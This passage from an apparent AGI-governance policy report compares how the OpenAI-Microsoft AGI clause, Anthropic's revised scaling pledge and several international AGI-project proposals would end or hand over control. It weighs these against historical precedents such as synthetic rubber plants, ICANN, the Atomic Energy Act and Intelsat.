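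Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but the trigger no longer had any effect once OpenAI's payments stopped depending on its technology. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause was gone. Microsoft said the new terms would make the partnership more predictable. They also let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider, shortly after Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

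If OpenAI had reached AGI, the original clause would have ended its main partner's access to the most valuable technology and given OpenAI more exclusive control than before, which is nearly the opposite of an exit condition. The clause also shows how hard it is to use AGI as a trigger. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing it, and a great deal of money depended on a definition that specialists don't agree on. The two companies eventually chose to use dates instead.

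Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. A rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only fall behind less careful ones. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries, estimating that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This argument would not apply to a centralized AGI project with a large lead.

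Anthropic could make the change because its pledge was unilateral. No outside party had a right to object or claim damages, as Microsoft would have had under its contract. The pledge was also vague on an important point. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities that would place a model at its next safety level, though it expected to reach that level within two years.

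### The terms side by side

| Text | What would end the arrangement | Date | Who would receive control | Who decides | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's treaty | The development of AGI, plus five years | 2045 at the latest | Left to later negotiation | An expert committee on AGI; the members on everything else | Loss of AI trade, by a two-thirds vote |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Nothing; risk thresholds can pause it | None | Nobody | A board with powers from Congress | The board withholds approval |
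| Scher and colleagues' halt | Evidence that superintelligence would be safe | None; a review every three years | Possibly a monitored global project | The Executive Council, by consensus | Sanctions, loss of hardware, military strikes |
| Bostrom's investment model | Nothing; shares change hands throughout | None | Investors in many countries | Shareholders and the host government | Ordinary company law |
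| AI Futures Project's slowdown | Superintelligence, built gradually | 2040 in the scenario | Many companies and countries | Mainly the United States and China | No state could safely defect |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, until April 2026 | AGI | None for the payments | OpenAI would keep the payments | An independent panel | Contract law |
| Anthropic's pledge, until February 2026 | Nothing; it only required a pause | None | Nobody | Anthropic | None |

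### Precedents for each kind of term

The synthetic rubber plants are the best precedent for a fixed date. The US Commerce Department's role in internet names is the clearest warning, because the department could extend its own deadline. MacAskill's 2045 date would work like the rubber timetable if the United States needed its partners' consent to change it. Without that requirement, the United States could extend the date itself, as the Commerce Department could. The proposal doesn't require founding members' agreement, and that omission matters more than the choice of year.

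MacAskill combines a date with a condition better than the Commerce Department did. The department's condition, a stable successor, could only delay the handover. MacAskill sets the deadline at a date or the arrival of AGI, "whichever comes sooner", so his condition can only bring it forward.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a discouraging precedent for a condition with no date. It banned industrial exchanges until Congress made a declaration on safeguards, which Congress never did. The halt treaty has a similar condition, but two governments, rather than one legislature, would decide whether it had been met. Scher and colleagues cite another part of the same Act, the "born secret" rule on nuclear information, as a precedent for restricting research. The rule has lasted eighty years, which supports their claim that such restrictions are feasible but is also a reason to doubt that governments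 would lift them promptly once the danger had passed.

The court-supervised breakup of AT&T suggests choosing a judge who is independent of whoever holds control. MacAskill's expert committee would be independent only if the American majority did not appoint it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be closer to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also got its powers from Congress but could keep the bombs only while the President supported it. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft created is a weak precedent, because the companies dropped its role six months later without ever using the panel.

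A handover is easier when a successor already exists, as ICANN did when the United States gave up its role in internet names. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would have to design the successor after AGI had arrived, possibly in a hurry. He does list one possible recipient, a private company, which could receive the project's intellectual property by a two-thirds vote. Going by the rubber sales, that company would probably be the project's own contractor.

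Share sales, which Bostrom's model depends on, have a mixed record. The US government sold its entire uranium enrichment company to the public, but Intelsat's former signatories kept most of their shares for years after privatization. Early investors in an AGI company might be as slow to sell.

The closest precedent for physical safeguards such as kill switches and split weights is the decision to build GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. That decision has lasted, though the Pentagon no longer wanted the ability. American custody of the warheads offered to allied forces is a less encouraging precedent, because some members of Congress doubted that custody meant real control. Foreign partners holding a kill switch for a data centre in Texas would have similar doubts about the Americans guarding the building.

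Threats of punishment have worked best when the party making them had something the other side needed, as when the United States threatened Intelsat's access to the American market. The exclusion from AI trade that MacAskill proposes is a threat of this kind, but it would bind only countries weaker than the project. Scher and colleagues go much further by authorising force. They avoid Baruch's dispute over the veto by letting any party act first and explain itself afterwards. They also forbid using an attack to take territory or change a government, and they require the Executive Council to review it. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, those two countries would review the attack.
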